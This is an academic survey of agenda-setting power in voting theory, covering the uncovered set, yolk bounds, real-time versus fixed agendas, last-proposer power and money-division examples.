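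In a policy space, a candidate may spread her choices so that no single point has positive probability. Banks and colleagues therefore change what she announces across a small region of covered policies. This works as long as small changes in two policies do not reverse a strict majority between them, which is true when voters' preferences are continuous. Without this condition, the result can fail. In their example, the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number x below one half loses only to x + ½, and all other pairs tie. Every policy below one half is covered, but there is an equilibrium in which both candidates choose at random from these policies, because a candidate who switched to any other policy would have no chance of meeting the only one it could beat.

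The repaired result shows where any equilibria must lie, but not that any exist. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003), in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, still described their existence as an unsolved problem for a finite electorate. They did show that the uncovered set cannot expand abruptly when voters' preferences change slightly from a pattern with a Condorcet winner. Therefore, if ideal points are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the uncovered set shrinks towards the distribution's centre as the number of voters grows.

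### Mapping the uncovered set

Feld and colleagues tightened McKelvey's bound on the uncovered set's distance from the centre c, from 4r to 3.7r, by calculating that a point 0.4r from c covers any point 3.7r away in the opposite direction. They also found that c is uncovered and that no circle smaller than the yolk can contain the whole uncovered set, so a large yolk always means a large uncovered set.

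In 1987, Richard Hartley and Marc Kilgour worked out the exact boundary of the uncovered set for three voters. If the ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set is the whole triangle, whose corners are 2r from c. In other triangles, it leaves out areas near the more extreme voters. Even in the equilateral case, a setter who leaves the covering policies off her agenda can reach outcomes outside the uncovered set. Miller shows that if the status quo is c, the policies that c does not cover extend up to about 3.6r away, well outside the triangle.

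With more voters, the exact boundary cannot be computed because that would require comparing infinitely many points. Bianco and colleagues approximated it by computer, laying a grid of points over the policy space and searching for those that no other grid point covers. This can create small errors at the edges, where a point just outside the true set may look uncovered because the point that covers it falls between grid points.

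Their maps of the House showed uncovered sets that were larger than they expected from earlier work and leaned towards the majority party. Miller traces both features to the yolk, which is large and off-centre when parties are polarised. He also explains why the uncovered set is smaller than four yolk radii would suggest. The region that c does not cover has a compact core with a radius of about 2.5r and several spikes that reach nearly to 4r. Other points near c leave uncovered regions with similar cores, but their spikes point in different directions. A policy must be in all of these regions to be uncovered, which rules out the spikes and leaves only the common core.

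The boundary of the uncovered set is therefore usually about 2r to 2.5r from c, or up to 3r when most voters are near the edge of the distribution. Miller finds that only points within about 0.5r of c matter for drawing the boundary, so a search can concentrate there. He estimates that when voters are normally distributed, the uncovered set takes up about 0.7% of the area containing nearly all the ideal points with 101 voters, and about 0.2% with 435. In the map of the polarised House, it takes up about 5% of the area that the ideal points enclose.

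### Dividing a fixed sum

The yolk's limits depend on distance preferences, under which voters care about every issue and prefer policies closer to their ideal point. They do not apply when people divide a fixed sum and each cares only about her own share. Epstein (1997), in *Uncovering some subtleties of the uncovered set*, found that with such purely distributive preferences the uncovered set includes nearly every efficient division. Penn (2006), in *The Banks Set in Infinite Spaces*, found that with three people, all versions of the uncovered set, and even the Banks set, leave out only a negligible fraction of the possible divisions.

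By the two-step principle, when three people divide a dollar, any division x that gives something to at least two of them is uncovered. Suppose another division y beats x. Then two people, A and B, get more under y than under x, and the third, C, gets less. At least one of A and B has a positive share under x, so suppose A does. Let z be a division that gives A nothing, gives C slightly more than y does but less than x does, and gives B the rest. B and C prefer z to y, so z beats y. A and C prefer x to z, so x beats z. So x reaches y in two steps.

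This gives a setter almost complete control. Suppose the status quo gives each person a third of the dollar, and the setter wants as much as possible for person 1. She announces two divisions. The first gives 99 cents to person 1 and one cent to person 2, and the second gives 50 cents each to persons 1 and 3.

If the equal division survives the first vote, persons 1 and 3 will replace it with the second proposal, which leaves person 2 with nothing. Person 2 therefore votes with person 1 for the first proposal, and both vote to keep it in the second round. If the setter had only one proposal, or if the status quo came last, she would have to give two people more than a third each, so person 1 would get less than 67 cents.

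Epstein concludes that the uncovered set is of doubtful use as a general prediction, and that predicting who gets what requires modeling the institutions explicitly. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, are more optimistic. They find that the uncovered set can be much smaller than the set of all allocations in a wider class of budget problems, where people may also value money that goes to others or to shared projects.

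In one of their settings, three people can divide a dollar among themselves or spend some of it on a public project worth b dollars to each of them for every dollar spent. If b is more than one half, spending the whole dollar on the project is a Condorcet winner. Under any other allocation, the combined benefit of any two people is less than 2b, so at least one of them is worse off than with the project alone. Since this holds for every pair, at least two of the three are worse off. The uncovered set is then a single policy, and a setter who starts from it cannot move the group anywhere else. With no public project, the three people would accept almost any division she wanted.

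## A setter who chooses each proposal as the votes unfold

The setters described so far announce a list of proposals and keep to it. In practice, a committee chair can often wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues model such a setter, who uses a real-time agenda. She makes one proposal per round under the amendment procedure, and everyone knows the finite number of rounds, T. Voters are strategic, and each votes as if their own vote were decisive.

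A setter who chooses proposals in real time can fit each one to the default she faces, but she can no longer commit to later proposals in advance. In many of the fixed agendas above, the second proposal worked as a threat because voters knew she would have to make it. Without that commitment, voters expect her to propose whatever suits her best when the time comes, so they ignore any threat she would not want to carry out.

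Ali and colleagues justify assuming a known deadline by pointing to policies tied to particular dates. A legislature cannot negotiate this year's budget after the year has ended, and each vote takes time, so the number of rounds is limited. Their results also hold if the voters learn the deadline late, as long as enough rounds remain when they do.

### One favourite improvement per round

The setter's *favourite improvement* on a policy x, written φ(x), is the policy she likes best among x itself and the policies that beat it. If she likes x at least as much as every policy that beats it, then φ(x) = x and x is *unimprovable*. The notation φ^t(x) means the result of t favourite improvements in a row, starting from x.

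Ali and colleagues prove that with finitely many policies and no indifference, a game with T rounds always ends at φ^T(x0). The proof works back from the last round. With one round left, the setter can pass any policy that beats the default or keep the default, so she chooses her favorite of these, φ(x0).

Now suppose the claim holds for T − 1 rounds, and consider a game with T rounds. If the setter's first proposal y passes, the outcome will be φ^(T−1)(y). If it fails, the outcome will be q = φ^(T−1)(x0). A majority passes y only if the outcome it leads to is at least as good for them as q. So whatever she proposes, the setter ends up with q or a policy that beats q, and the best of these for her is φ(q). She can get it by proposing φ(x0), because T − 1 further improvements from there lead to φ^T(x0), which equals φ(q).

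The setter can therefore treat every round as if it were the last and propose her favourite improvement on the current default. Other proposals may work equally well, but they all lead to the same outcome.

### The four-policy example in real time

In the three-voter example, the setter ranks the policies w, x, y, z from best to worst. Her favourite improvement on z is y, on y it is x, and on x it is w. The table compares the outcome she gets by choosing proposals in real time with her best outcome from a fixed agenda.

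| Initial default | One round | Two rounds | Three or more rounds | Best fixed agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w | w |
| z | y | x | w | x |

Starting from z, the setter needs three rounds to get w, which no fixed agenda can reach because z covers it. She proposes y, then x, then w, the same sequence that worked with sincere voters, though the voters now pass these proposals for a different reason.

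| Round | Default | Proposal | Outcome if it passes | Outcome if it fails | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | y | x | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | x | w | w | x | 1 and 3 |

In every round the voters are in effect choosing between w and x, so the same two voters support every proposal, whereas a different pair passed each one when voters were sincere. In the first round, voter 1 votes for y, her last choice, over z, her favourite. Voter 2 votes against y although she prefers it to z.

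When the setter announced the same list in advance, strategic voters stopped at y because they knew that w would come next and lose to y. A setter who chooses in real time and still faces y in the last round proposes x instead, and x beats y. Voters can no longer keep y, so a majority settles for w.

With three rounds, the setter could also propose w at once. Voters 1 and 3 would pass it because rejecting it would lead to x. With only two rounds, she has to propose y first and x second. If she proposed x first and it passed, she would replace it with w in the second round. Voters 2 and 3 would foresee this and reject x, because rejecting it would lead to y, which they prefer to w.

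The setter needs at least three rounds to gain by choosing proposals as the votes unfold instead of fixing the agenda in advance. After one or two rounds, the outcome is at most two majority steps from the default, and a fixed agenda can reach any such policy.

### Manipulable problems

A choice problem is *manipulable* if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that with n policies and at least n − 1 rounds, the setter gets her favourite from every initial default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

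The theorem follows from the result about repeated improvements. Each improvement takes the setter to a policy she likes better, so after at most n − 1 of them she reaches one she cannot improve. In a manipulable problem, the only such policy is her favourite. If the problem is not manipulable, some other policy is unimprovable, and if it is the initial default, it stays in place however many rounds there are.

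Manipulability depends on the setter's preferences as well as the voters'. Suppose a different setter, who ranks the policies z, y, x, w, faces the same three voters. Only x beats y, and she likes x less than y. If the default is y, she can never move the group to z, even though majority preferences still form a cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, the problem is manipulable only if that policy is the setter's favourite, because no majority will vote to replace it.

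Ali and colleagues note that when the list of policies is finite and each person's payoffs from them vary freely, a problem is manipulable with positive probability, but not with probability one. The result is different for problems with several continuous issues.

The number of rounds in the theorem grows with the length of the list, so the result could be irrelevant for something like a budget, which can take millions of values. Ali and colleagues therefore consider continuous policy spaces and fine grids of points within them. They show that in a manipulable problem, whenever the setter is more than a given distance from her best payoff, she can gain at least some fixed amount. Suppose her payoffs run from 0 to 100, and whenever she is more than 5 short of the maximum she can pass something worth at least 2 more to her. Then 50 rounds are enough to bring her within 5 of the maximum, whatever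 the default is. On a sufficiently fine grid, a fixed number of rounds is enough however many points the grid has.

### One, two and three issues

On a single issue, a real-time agenda adds almost nothing to the setter's power. In the earlier budget referendum, one proposal moved policy from 60 to almost 140. After that, a majority would accept only budgets closer to the median voter's ideal of 100, which the setter likes less. Every budget between 100 and her own ideal is unimprovable, so further rounds do not help her.

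With two issues, a setter can also get stuck. The council in the earlier example has voters at (0, 0), (60, 0) and (0, 60), a default of (20, 20), and a setter who wants (50, 50). Her favourite improvement on the default is (40, 40), or a point just short of it if voters reject proposals when they are indifferent. She can't get any closer after that. Voter 1's ideal point, (40, 40) and the setter's ideal point lie in that order on a straight line, so any point closer to the setter's ideal is farther from voter 1's. The only points that voters 2 and 3 both prefer to (40, 40) lie in a narrow region between (40, 40) and (20, 20), and the setter likes all of them less. She stays 14.1 from her ideal point, while the fixed agenda in the previous section got her within 7.1.

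Ali and colleagues explain in their paper's online appendix that manipulability always fails with two issues if the setter's ideal point is outside the smallest convex region that contains all the voters' ideal points. On the council, the unimprovable points form only a line segment, from (30, 30) to (50, 50), but the setter's own best proposals lead her onto it, and she stops there. If her ideal point were inside the voters' triangle, the problem would be manipulable. The three smaller triangles that join her ideal point to each pair of voters would then have only that point in common, so any other policy would lie outside one of them. The two voters at that triangle's corners would agree with her on some move.

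With three or more issues and distance preferences, almost every problem is manipulable. For three issues, the condition is that no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in one plane. With more issues, this must hold for every set of three issues. Points placed at random almost always meet the condition.

To see why this is enough, take three issues and any policy x at a distance R from the setter's ideal point. Consider the plane through x at right angles to the line from x to her ideal point. Moving policy a short distance ε within this plane raises her squared distance from it by only ε². Also moving it ε²/R towards her lowers her squared distance by almost 2ε², so she gains overall. If the move within the plane takes policy towards a voter's ideal point, that voter's squared distance falls roughly in proportion to ε, which outweighs the effects of order ε² when ε is small enough.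 The setter therefore only needs a direction within the plane that brings policy closer to a majority of the voters.

To find one, we project every voter's ideal point perpendicularly onto the plane. A line through x in this plane contains the projections of at most two voters, because the ideal points of three such voters would share a plane with the setter's. We draw the line from x to the projection of some voter i. At least n − 2 of the other voters have projections off this line, and since n − 2 is odd, at least (n − 1)/2 of them are on the same side. A small move from x to that side, tilted slightly towards voter i, benefits these voters and voter i, who together form a majority.

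With two issues, the plane becomes a line, so policy can move in only two directions along it. At (40, 40) on the council, voter 2 prefers one direction, voter 3 prefers the other, and voter 1 gains from neither. With a third issue, the setter has more directions to try.

Suppose the council also decides on parks. All three voters want to spend 10 more on them, the setter wants no change, and the default is no change. From (40, 40, 0), she can now propose (41, 41, 3). Voters 2 and 3 accept because the extra money for parks makes up for the slightly worse position on roads and schools. The setter's distance from her ideal falls from 14.1 to 13.1. With enough rounds, she can get as close as she likes to (50, 50, 0), which gives parks no extra money and which all three voters like less than the original default.

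Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter can gain by bundling an issue that is already settled in her favour with the ones she wants to change. They also point out that even if the voters' ideal points are close together and the default is among them, a setter whose ideal point is far away can eventually move policy all the way to it. With a fixed agenda, she could move policy only slightly beyond the default, because the yolk would be small.

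The yolk still limits how fast she can move. Each favourite improvement beats the policy before it, so by the two-radius rule the policy after T rounds is less than d + 2rT from the yolk's centre, where d is the default's distance from the centre and r is the yolk's radius. With r = 0.05 and d = 0.3, as in the earlier example, a setter whose ideal point is 3 from the centre needs at least 28 rounds to reach it. She probably needs more, because she and a majority must both prefer each step. A legislature may therefore not have time for all the votes a setter needs to gain dictatorial power over several issues.

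The proof relies on distance preferences. Ali and colleagues cite a related 2023 result by John Duggan and Zizhen Ma that covers more general smooth preferences but requires at least four issues.

### Dividing money

When policies can move money between people, the setter needs far fewer rounds. Ali and colleagues define a *distribution problem* by two properties. First, if someone has less than the most she could get, then either someone else has more than their own minimum or some change would benefit everyone. Second, if someone has more than her minimum, taking something from her can make everyone else better off.

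Any distribution problem is manipulable. If the setter does not have her maximum, she can either propose something that benefits everyone or take something from one voter and share it among herself and all the others. Since at most one voter loses, the proposal passes even under rules that require a large majority, as long as no single voter has a veto. Allowing money transfers turns any choice into a distribution problem and so makes it manipulable.

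Under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough for the setter to take a whole dollar. Suppose three voters have 50, 30 and 20 cents, and the setter has nothing. In each round she takes the share of the voter who has the most.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial default | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
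| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With more voters, she can take everything from just under half of them in each round, so after two rounds only one voter has money, which she takes in the third. If a proposal needs q of n votes, she can take everything from n − q voters in each round, so she needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. With 100 voters and a three-quarters rule, that is four rounds. A higher threshold means more rounds, but she can still take everything unless the rule requires unanimity.

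The outcome can also be wasteful. If the setter can choose public projects and decide who receives the benefits and who pays, she builds every project, even those that cost more than they are worth, and makes the voters bear all the costs. She does not have to give the voters anything in the end, because her power comes from her ability to redistribute money.

### Voters who are indifferent

The three-round result depends on how indifferent voters vote. In the first round, voters 1 and 2 know they will end up with nothing whether or not the proposal passes. If it passes, the setter takes the whole dollar, and if it fails, voter 3 keeps 20 cents.

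Suppose voters 1 and 2 vote against the setter whenever they are indifferent, except in the last two rounds. Ali and colleagues show that voter 3 then keeps her 20 cents however many rounds there are. The setter cannot win over voters 1 and 2 by offering them a little more in an early round, because everyone knows the setter will take it back later.

They exclude such behaviour by requiring equilibria to be *non-capricious*. A voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes may favour the setter's proposal or oppose it, but she must vote the same way every time she faces a choice between them. The outcome must also depend only on the current default and the number of rounds left.

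In the last round of the example, voters choose between giving the setter everything and leaving voter 3 with 20 cents. The setter could win over voters 1 and 2 by offering each a fraction of a cent, but she would always prefer to offer a smaller fraction. An equilibrium can therefore exist only if they vote for her proposal when it gives them nothing. Voters face the same choice of final outcomes in the first round, so consistency requires voters 1 and 2 to vote the same way there.

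With this condition, the main theorem extends to continuous spaces. Given enough rounds, the setter can get as close as she likes to her best payoff from any default if and only if the problem is manipulable. Anyone who expects voters to oppose the setter out of spite, at least when doing so doesn't lower their own payoffs, has reason to doubt this result for divisions of money. The fine-grid version of the theorem avoids this objection by assuming that no one is ever indifferent, but it also gets the setter only close to her maximum.

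### Other procedures and voting rules

Successive agendas give a setter more power than the amendment procedure when she fixes the list of proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues show that this difference disappears when she chooses each proposal as the votes unfold. For a given number of rounds and a finite set of policies without ties, both procedures lead to the same outcome, φ^T(x0). So does a procedure in which the setter may move at any point to adopt the current default and adjourn.

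In the four-policy example with three rounds and default z, a setter whose first accepted proposal takes effect and ends the voting proposes w in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 accept w because, if it is rejected, she will get x in the two remaining rounds. If voting continues after a proposal is accepted, she can instead reach w through y and x.

The equivalence requires that, at every stage, the setter can either propose every policy with a clause that ends the voting or propose every policy without one. Suppose she can propose x only without the clause, and w, y and z only with it. Starting from z, she then gets only y. To reach x from z, she would have to pass y without the clause or x with it, and the rules allow neither.

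The proof also works under any voting rule other than simple majority. The favourite improvement is then the setter's best policy among the default and the policies that some winning group of voters prefers to the default, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

### Voters who differ in foresight or act together

In the four-policy example, a real-time setter gets her favourite if the voters are all strategic or all sincere. Ali and colleagues leave open whether she also does so when the two types are mixed, and suspect that the answer depends on which voters look ahead and how. The example supports their suspicion. Suppose one of the three voters is strategic, the other two are sincere, and the setter knows which is which. With z as the default and three rounds, the outcome is w if the strategic voter is voter 1, x if it is voter 2, and y if it is voter 3.

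When voter 2 is strategic, x cannot replace y without her vote. She withholds it until the last round, because x would otherwise be replaced by w, her last choice. When voter 3 is strategic, y cannot replace z without her vote. She also waits until the last round, because y would otherwise be replaced by x, her last choice. A single voter who looks ahead can therefore protect the group better than three such voters can, because she can count on the others to vote for their immediate preferences.

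Voters might also form blocs so that the setter cannot play them off against one another. In the example, voters 1 and 3 could keep z if they could make a binding deal, just as they could under a fixed agenda. Ali and colleagues do not analyse such agreements. They also leave open what happens when a committee controls the agenda, where the committee's own rules would affect which proposals reach the floor.

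Their setter also knows every voter's preferences. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a setter who keeps making proposals until one passes, while voters have private information about circumstances that affect them all. If everyone's information is equally precise, a very patient setter can do as well as she would with full information. If one voter's information is much more precise, the setter's power depends on how far the voters' preferences differ. Evdokimov finds that the setter can benefit from being unable to commit to a single proposal and from a rule that requires more votes for passage.

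### When the last proposer has the power

In many legislatures, more than one member makes proposals. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002), in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, study members who take turns proposing in a known order, with the same rules for voting and changing the default. They find that controlling the last proposal can give a member as much power as controlling the entire agenda.

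Suppose five members each have a local project that is worth 50 to that member and nothing to the others. Every member bears a cost of 10 if project 1 goes ahead, 11 for project 2, 12 for project 3, 13 for project 4 and 14 for project 5. The default is to build nothing, and member 5 makes the last proposal.

If member 5 makes the only proposal, she needs two other votes, so she offers projects 1, 2 and 5. Members 1, 2 and 5 each gain 15, and members 3 and 4 each lose 35. If member 4 proposes first and nothing passes in her round, member 5 will then pass projects 1, 2 and 5. But if member 4 proposes project 5 alone and it passes, member 5 will leave it in place. Members 3 and 4 would rather lose 14 than 35, so they vote with member 5 for project 5 alone, although every member except member 5 would rather build nothing.

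Member 5 needs the freedom to respond to the first round. If she had to propose project 5 alone whatever happened in that round, the other four members would reject it twice and keep the default. By the two-step theorem, a committed setter could also get project 5 alone by announcing it first and projects 1, 2 and 5 second. Member 5 gets the same result in real time while controlling only the last proposal.

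In *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004) prove a general version for groups of at least five. They assume that any one project costs less than any group of projects just short of a majority, and that every coalition no larger than a bare majority would gain from building its members' projects. Under these assumptions, if the last proposer also proposes in an earlier round, or if more than a bare majority of the members get to propose, her project is the only one built, whatever the default.

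The last proposer's best successful proposal includes her own project and the projects of at most a bare majority of members, counting herself, whatever the default. The members it leaves out and the last proposer together form a majority that would prefer her project alone to this proposal. Her project alone is therefore a Condorcet winner among the outcomes that can survive the last round. Bernheim and colleagues also prove that the group always chooses a Condorcet winner if at least a majority of members can make proposals, or if that outcome is the favourite of a member who can make proposals.

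This second result also shows that sharing the right to propose protects the majority when there is a Condorcet winner. On a single issue, the median voter's ideal is a Condorcet winner, so a group in which most members can propose will choose it. With one setter, the budget in the earlier example stays near 140. When there is no Condorcet winner, letting more members propose can have the opposite effect. In the five-member example, one proposal leads to three projects, while two proposals from different members lead to one.

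The full result requires many members to have a turn proposing, but Bernheim and colleagues show that a few rounds are usually enough. Suppose there are 101 members, each project costs less than any two others together, and nobody proposes twice in a row. With three rounds, at least 99.5% of the possible orders of proposers result in only the last proposer's project, whatever the default. With two rounds, the guaranteed share falls to about 49%.

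A randomly chosen last proposer in such a group still gets her way with a probability of at least 99% even if members learn who will propose next only one round ahead, as long as they learn of the deadline by the start of the third-last round. With no advance notice, she may lose this power. Bernheim and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that uncertainty about the procedure might limit it.

When passing a proposal ends the discussion, the advantage can instead go to the first proposer. Ali and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ali, Bernheim and Xiaochen Fan on dividing a dollar under such a rule. The first proposer takes the whole dollar if members can partly predict who will have bargaining power next.

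### Proposers chosen at random

Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, suggest choosing proposers at random as a remedy for agenda power. They consider an amendment procedure on a single issue in which a randomly chosen member makes the proposal in each round.

A proposer in an early round has to consider who might propose next. Suppose members' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the default is 0, and the first of two proposers has an ideal point of 0. If she leaves the default in place, the last proposer can pass any policy from 0 to 1 and will propose her own ideal point. The first proposer's expected loss, measured by squared distance, is then one third. If she proposes the median, 0.5, no later proposal can defeat it, so her loss is certain to be one quarter. She therefore proposes the median, and members with less extreme views have even more reason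 to do so.

Gersbach and Valkanova show that two rounds are enough to reach the median if the default or the first proposer is not extreme, or if the distribution of ideal points is fairly symmetric. With more skewed distributions, a proposer at the far end may gamble that the next proposer will share her views. Even then, the probability of reaching the median within six rounds is above 96.8%. Sincere and strategic voters choose the same winner in each round, so the result does not depend on voters' foresight.

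These results assume a very large group, a publicly known distribution of ideal points that is not too lopsided, and a single issue, so a Condorcet winner always exists. Gersbach and Valkanova leave majority cycles, where a real-time setter has the most power, to future work. *Propose or Vote*, a related 2025 paper, describes a procedure that selects the Condorcet winner in a single round of voting when the distribution of ideal points is public.

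Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that the same conditions that protect an institution from agenda manipulation expose it to capture by special interests. Their result covers a wide range of agenda rules and applies even when the effects of policies are uncertain and a legislature can experiment.

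## When commitment to a fixed agenda pays

In the four-policy example, a setter who chooses each proposal as the votes unfold gets her favourite policy, which no fixed agenda could give her. In other problems she does better with a fixed agenda, because promising to make a proposal she will later dislike can change how people vote now. Her gain depends on the kind of promise she can make.

### Plans that respond to the votes

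The strongest promise the setter could make is a *contingent plan*, which names a proposal for every default she might face in each round. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their 2023 article, shows that with such a plan and enough rounds, she can get any policy that a chain of majority defeats links to x0, and no other.

Suppose that a1 beats x0, a2 beats a1, and so on for K steps up to y. The agenda setter can reach y by committing to a plan with K rounds. In each round, she proposes the policy that comes after the current default on the chain, and once y is the default she leaves it alone. If a proposal fails, she repeats it in the next round.

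Each policy in the chain beats the one before it, so the voters move one place along the chain in the last round. Now suppose that with m rounds left they always move m places, or as far as y. With m + 1 rounds left, they will end up one place further along if they pass the proposal than if they reject it. A majority prefers the further policy, so it passes the proposal. The voters therefore move K places in K rounds, to y.

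The other half of the proof follows from the earlier result about voting trees. Any plan works like a tree with one branch that ends at x0, because x0 stays in place if the voters reject every proposal. The plan's outcome is therefore either x0 or a policy at the end of a chain that starts from x0.

In the 2023 article, Ali and colleagues claim this half only for plans that involve no chance and depend just on which policy won each vote. They conjecture that it also holds for plans that depend on how individuals voted. Such a plan would let the setter threaten particular voters, who would then no longer face a choice between just two outcomes.

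A contingent plan would give the council's setter exactly what she wants, even with strategic voters. Her chain from (20, 20) runs through (39, 39), (39, −38) and (−37, −38) to (50, 50). In each of the four rounds, the voters are in effect choosing between (50, 50) and (−37, −38). Voters 2 and 3 much prefer (50, 50), so they pass every proposal. They even vote for the deep cuts of (−37, −38) in the third round, because if they refused, she would propose the same cuts in the last round, and voters 1 and 3 would pass them.

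As earlier sections proved, a setter who commits to a fixed agenda gets her favourite among the policies within two majority steps of x0. Without commitment, she ends up at the end of her chain of favourite improvements. She could write either strategy down in advance as a contingent plan, so her best contingent plan is never worse for her than either one.

In a manipulable problem with enough rounds, a contingent plan is no better than setting the agenda in real time, because the real-time setter already gets her favourite policy. With few rounds, a contingent plan can help, because the best short chain may begin with a policy that is not her favourite improvement on the default.

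### A policy that every voter likes best

Ali and colleagues use a second example with four policies to show what a setter can lose if she cannot commit. As before, she ranks the policies w, x, y, z, and the default is z. They specify only the majority preferences, but three voters are enough to produce them. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks the policies x, w, y, z, voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them x, z, w, y. Three of the six pairwise contests have a different winner than in the first example.

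| Contest | Winner in the earlier example | Winner in this example |
|---|---|---|
| w against x | w, 2–1 | x, 3–0 |
| w against y | y, 2–1 | w, 2–1 |
| w against z | z, 3–0 | z, 2–1 |
| x against y | x, 2–1 | x, 3–0 |
| x against z | z, 2–1 | x, 3–0 |
| y against z | y, 2–1 | y, 2–1 |

Every voter likes x best, so x is a Condorcet winner. Yet the setter can get w by leaving x out and announcing a fixed agenda of w and then y. If z survives the first vote, voters 1 and 2 will replace it with y. If w passes, voters 1 and 3 will keep it against y. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between w and y, and voters 1 and 3 choose w. Voter 3 prefers z to w, but keeping z would lead to y, her last choice.

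Suppose she has the same two rounds but cannot bind herself. If w fails, she will face z in the last round. She could propose y, as she threatened, but x would also pass, and she prefers x to y. The voters know she will propose x, their favourite policy, so all three reject w. No other first proposal works, since no majority prefers anything to x. More rounds do not help her either, for the same reason.

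The threat to offer y works only if it is binding, because carrying it out would leave the setter with her third choice when she could have her second. Without a binding commitment, she loses w because she is free to offer x. If a rule barred her from offering x, she would not need to commit. Her best offer against z in the last round would then be y, so voters 1 and 3 would accept w in the first.

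The setter's commitment can work even if voters have some doubt that she will keep her word. Suppose each voter values the policies at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and believes that if w fails the setter will offer y with probability p and x otherwise. For voter 1, accepting w is worth 2 and rejecting it is worth p + 3(1 − p), so she accepts if p is above one half. For voter 3, accepting is worth 1 and rejecting is worth 3(1 − p), so she accepts if p is above two thirds. Voter 2 always rejects w, her last choice. The setter therefore needs both of the others, and w fails if they think the chance that she will back down is more than one in three.

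The setter's outcome, w, again lies outside the uncovered set, which here is {x} because x covers every other policy. The default, z, does not cover w, since y beats z but not w, so she can still reach w.

### Why either kind of setter can do better

The table compares the setter's best outcomes in this example, the earlier one and the council with two issues, assuming she has enough rounds.

| Problem and initial default | Contingent plan | Fixed agenda | Real-time agenda |
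|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier four-policy example, z | w | x | w |
| Example with a unanimous favourite, z | w | w | x |
| Council, (20, 20) | (50, 50) | (51, 43) or better | just short of (40, 40) |

In the earlier example, w is three steps from z. To reach w, the setter must be ready to propose x in the last round if y is the default, and w if x is the default. A fixed agenda can contain only one of these proposals for that round. She does not need to commit to either proposal in advance, because she will want to make it if the corresponding default arises.

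When every voter likes x best, the setter can get from z to w in two steps, through y. But she prefers x to y, so without commitment she goes to x, and no majority will then vote to leave it. On the council, no fixed agenda leads to (50, 50), because the default covers it. Nor can the setter reach it in real time, because her best immediate proposal takes her to a point from which no majority will let her move closer to it.

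A fixed agenda is most useful to a setter who might otherwise take a quick gain that keeps her from reaching a better outcome. Ali and colleagues note that a contingent plan is always at least as good for her as a fixed or real-time agenda, but that either of those two can be better, or they can tie.

### When voters nearly agree

With three or more issues, a real-time setter rarely gets stuck. As the previous section noted, she can eventually move policy to a distant ideal point even if the voters nearly agree, while a fixed agenda keeps policy near the default. Whether commitment pays therefore depends on how much time she has. Suppose the default and every voter's ideal point lie within a distance of 1 from some point o, while the setter's ideal point is 100 away. A proposal can pass only if at least one voter is closer to it than to the current default, so each vote moves policy less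 than 2 farther from o.

The outcome of a fixed agenda is therefore less than 5 from o, however many proposals are on the list. A real-time setter needs at least 50 rounds to reach her ideal point, and with ten rounds she is still less than 21 from o.

If the voters and the default are ten times closer together, the limit for a fixed agenda falls to 0.5, while a real-time setter needs at least 500 rounds. A real-time setter can therefore hurt voters who nearly agree much more than a fixed agenda can, but only if the deadline leaves her time for many votes. If the voters agree completely, their common ideal point beats everything else, and neither kind of setter can move policy away from it.

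### Deadlines as a form of commitment

A real-time setter can still commit in one way, because everyone knows which round is last. In the earlier four-policy example, she can propose x in the last round even though she would replace it with w if she had another round. Voters 1 and 3 accept w because they expect x if they refuse.

Two papers study bargaining with no last round. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, consider a single setter who can always return to a policy that has passed. After each round there is a small chance that the session ends, and otherwise it continues until she cannot or will not change the default. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, allow several proposers, and bargaining ends once each has either declined to amend the default or tried and failed. They have in mind committees that usually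 decide without a final vote, such as the European Union's Council of Ministers, which reaches more than 80% of its decisions that way.

Without a last round, the setter in the earlier four-policy example can move the group from a default of z only to y, and she cannot move it from y at all. If x became the default, she would immediately replace it with w, so voters treat a proposal of x as a proposal of w. Both y and z beat w, so neither w nor x can replace them. She can still pass y against z, because a majority prefers y and knows it will last.

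Diermeier and Fong give a procedure for finding the policies that last. When nobody is indifferent, it starts by keeping the setter's favourite policy and striking out every policy that her favourite beats. It then does the same with her favourite among the remaining policies, and continues until none remain. In this example, it keeps w and strikes out x, then keeps y and strikes out z. From any default, the setter gets her favourite among the kept policies that either beat the default or are the default.

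In Diermeier and Fong's introductory example, three members divide ten dollars in whole-dollar amounts, and the default gives them 3, 3 and 4. Member 1 sets the agenda and also votes. Members vote for a proposal unless it makes them worse off. If there is only one vote, the setter takes 7 dollars, leaves member 2 with 3 and gives member 3 nothing.

If the setter can return to the question, member 2 refuses an offer that leaves member 3 with nothing. If that offer passed, the setter would next propose taking all ten dollars, and member 3, with nothing left to lose, would not object. Member 2 therefore protects member 3's share to protect her own. The setter can pass only a division that treats the other two equally, so the setter gets 4 dollars and they get 3 each.

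With exactly two rounds, the setter would instead get all ten dollars. If the group keeps the default in the first round, the last round will end with 7, 3 and 0. Member 3 therefore expects nothing either way and has no reason to vote against 7, 3 and 0 in the first round. That division passes, and in the last round she has no reason to vote against giving the setter everything. The setter gets 7 dollars with one round, 10 with two, and 4 with no last round.

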